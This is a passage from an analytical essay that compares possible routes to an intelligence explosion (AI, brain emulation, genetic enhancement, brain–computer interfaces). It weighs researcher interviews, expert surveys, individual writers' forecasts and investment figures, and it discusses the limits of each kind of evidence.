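Participants offered several explanations for the divide. One former company researcher said people inside the laboratories had watched the models improve for years and had seen earlier objections fail. Company staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject, whereas a PhD student feared that academics who raised it would be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sceptics pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at such a company.

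Each side's explanation is a reason to discount the other side, and the interviews can't show which effect is strongest. First-hand knowledge seems more useful on narrow questions, such as how well a model runs experiments today, than on whether returns to research will hold up after full automation, since nobody has seen that happen.

Outsiders may also become less well informed. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, and four expected companies to release them to the public. If those ten are right, academics will increasingly judge systems they have never used, and surveys of academics will become a weaker guide to what AI can do.

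The sample was not meant to represent all AI researchers. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight at workshops on subjects such as self-improving models and AI for science. The other ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Anyone who thought the idea too silly to discuss was unlikely to have written such a paper and could easily decline an invitation, and most of those invited did not take part. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore good evidence that the worry is common among people who have thought about automated research, but it doesn't reliably show how common the worry is in the field as a whole.

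The interviews could not be used to rank the routes either, because Field and colleagues gave participants a definition of an intelligence explosion that mentions only AI. Under this definition, AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, faster each time, until the process can continue without people. A rapid rise in human intelligence would not count, however large. Two earlier interview studies that Field and colleagues mention, with eight and five researchers, were also about automating AI research.

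Definitions like this are common. Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise describe the explosion as a chain of events that starts with human-level AI. It is reasonable to restrict a study in this way, but nearly all the literature on intelligence explosions is about AI partly because some of it defines the term to cover only AI.

### Comparing answers from different surveys

Without a survey that covers several routes, the closest substitute is to compare separate surveys. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task. The neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* gave 2125 for the first emulation of a human brain. On these figures, AI would arrive 78 years earlier.

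The size of that gap is not very reliable. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents in the same survey when machines would be able to take over every *occupation* completely, and the median answer was 2116. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. The gap between the AI and emulation dates is only slightly larger, and it comes from two groups of experts who answered different questions. The neuroscientists may also have given little thought to how much advanced AI could speed up their field.

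The order of the two dates is more certain than the distance between them. Even on the later wording, AI researchers' median date comes before the neuroscientists' median for a human emulation. The order would change only if one of the professions were wrong by decades about its own subject. This is possible, but there is no obvious reason for AI researchers to be much too optimistic while neuroscientists are much too pessimistic. If anything, both groups may be tempted to expect success in their own field too soon.

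No similar comparison exists for genetic enhancement or brain–computer interfaces, because neither has an equivalent endpoint. Researchers could ask survey respondents when clinics will offer a gain of 15 IQ points, for example, but the answers would not show when enhanced people would start to speed up enhancement.

A better survey would ask everyone about the same outcome. It might ask how likely each route is to be the first to produce a mind far beyond the best humans, with "none of them this century" as an option. It would also have to ask which routes could then lead to continued self-improvement. The choice of experts would matter as much as the wording, because AI researchers and geneticists know little about each other's work, such as training runs or growing human eggs from skin cells. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 46% of one group and nobody in another chose emulation, which suggests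 that a single combined figure would mostly reflect how many people from each group the organisers had invited.

Some recent work assumes that AI is ahead. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence and whether its arrival would make any difference. It focuses on whether emulated people could reduce the risks while advanced AI is being developed. It treats emulation as a possible source of help during an AI-driven change, a much smaller role than Hanson gave it.

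### What individual writers expect

The best-known writers on the subject have often stated a preference, but they were not all answering the same question.

| Writer | What the writer was judging | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Which route is easier | Amplifying human intelligence |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Which route is more feasible | AI |
| Chalmers (2010) | Which methods can keep improving | Not brain emulation or biological brains alone |
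| Pearce (2012) | How humans could take part | People who edit their own genes, helped by AI |
| Bostrom (2014) | Which route reaches superintelligence first | Probably AI, with some chance for emulation |
| Hanson (2016) | Which human-level machines come first | Emulated brains |
| Kurzweil (2024) | Where the process leads | People merged with AI |
| Evans and colleagues (2026) | What form the next explosion takes | Societies of people and AI agents |

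Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the most careful ranking of the routes. He thought AI might well come first, but its timing was very hard to judge because it could depend on discoveries nobody had made. He gave emulation some chance of arriving sooner and thought it likely to succeed eventually, since it mainly needed better versions of existing technology. But he considered it fairly likely that rapid progress towards emulation would lead to AI first, as engineers borrowed from partly understood brains. He expected biological enhancement to be feasible but slow, and to produce at best a weak form of superintelligence.

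Bostrom's order has held up so far, though progress towards emulation had little to do with it.

Kurzweil's timetable puts human-level AI in 2029, before the brain implants he expects in the 2030s. He therefore agrees with Bostrom that AI will come first, though they disagree about the eventual outcome.

Yudkowsky could appear in the table twice, because he expects AI to come before enhancement but wants the reverse. His forecast also leaves room for other routes, since on his website he describes AI only as one of the technologies that could break the limit human brains have set on intelligence.

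Hanson is the clearest exception among the forecasters, but his argument that emulations would come first relied on AI progressing much more slowly than it since has.

Leading figures in the AI industry have gone further, declaring that the event has begun. In July 2026 Altman said "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year. They have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but their companies sell AI and depend on investors. Their claims are also hard to test, because "singularity" has no agreed threshold. METR's measurements of how fast models are improving are more useful than either announcement.

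These writers' arguments are better evidence than the number of writers who agree. The writers are few, they became well known partly because their views were striking, and several have worked together or argued with one another for decades. If they share an error, their agreement adds very little evidence.

### Where the money goes

Spending is a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024. The other sums in the table are examples, not totals for each field.

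| Field | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Corporate investment worldwide, 2024 | $252 billion |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Neuralink, one funding round, 2025 | $650 million |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Merge Labs, first funding round, 2026 | about $250 million |
| Brain research | The US government's BRAIN Initiative, 2024 | about $400 million |
| Embryo editing | Preventive, a start-up, 2025 | about $30 million |
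| Embryo selection | Nucleus, one funding round, 2025 | $14 million |

The five smaller amounts add up to about $1.3 billion, so the AI figure is nearly 190 times as large. The list leaves out many companies and government programmes, but even if the true total for the alternatives were ten times as large, the AI figure would still be about 19 times that total.

Most of this money is spent for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion. Investors in AI mainly expect to sell software and computing services. The BRAIN Initiative pays for basic neuroscience and research that may help to treat disease, and very little of its funding goes to emulation. Neuralink's present customers are patients. The figures therefore show that AI has the largest market, not that investors have compared the routes to superintelligence and chosen AI.

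A fairer comparison would include only money spent on making each loop work. Companies do not publish that figure for AI, but if 1% of the 2024 total had gone into AI systems that help to build better AI, that would be $2.5 billion, almost twice the sum of all the other amounts in the table. Nearly all of those other amounts would also shrink, because most of these organisations are not funding a loop in which enhanced people improve enhancement.

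Unlike a survey answer, investment also helps to bring about the result that investors expect, because it pays for chips, researchers and experiments. Any resulting revenue makes it easier to raise money for the next model.

The present balance could change. AI investment could fall quickly if revenues disappointed investors, and a safe way to make human eggs from skin cells would probably bring embryo selection far more money than it has now. Enhancement research is also cheap enough for a few wealthy people to change its prospects. One percent of one year's AI investment would fund about 80 start-ups the size of Preventive.
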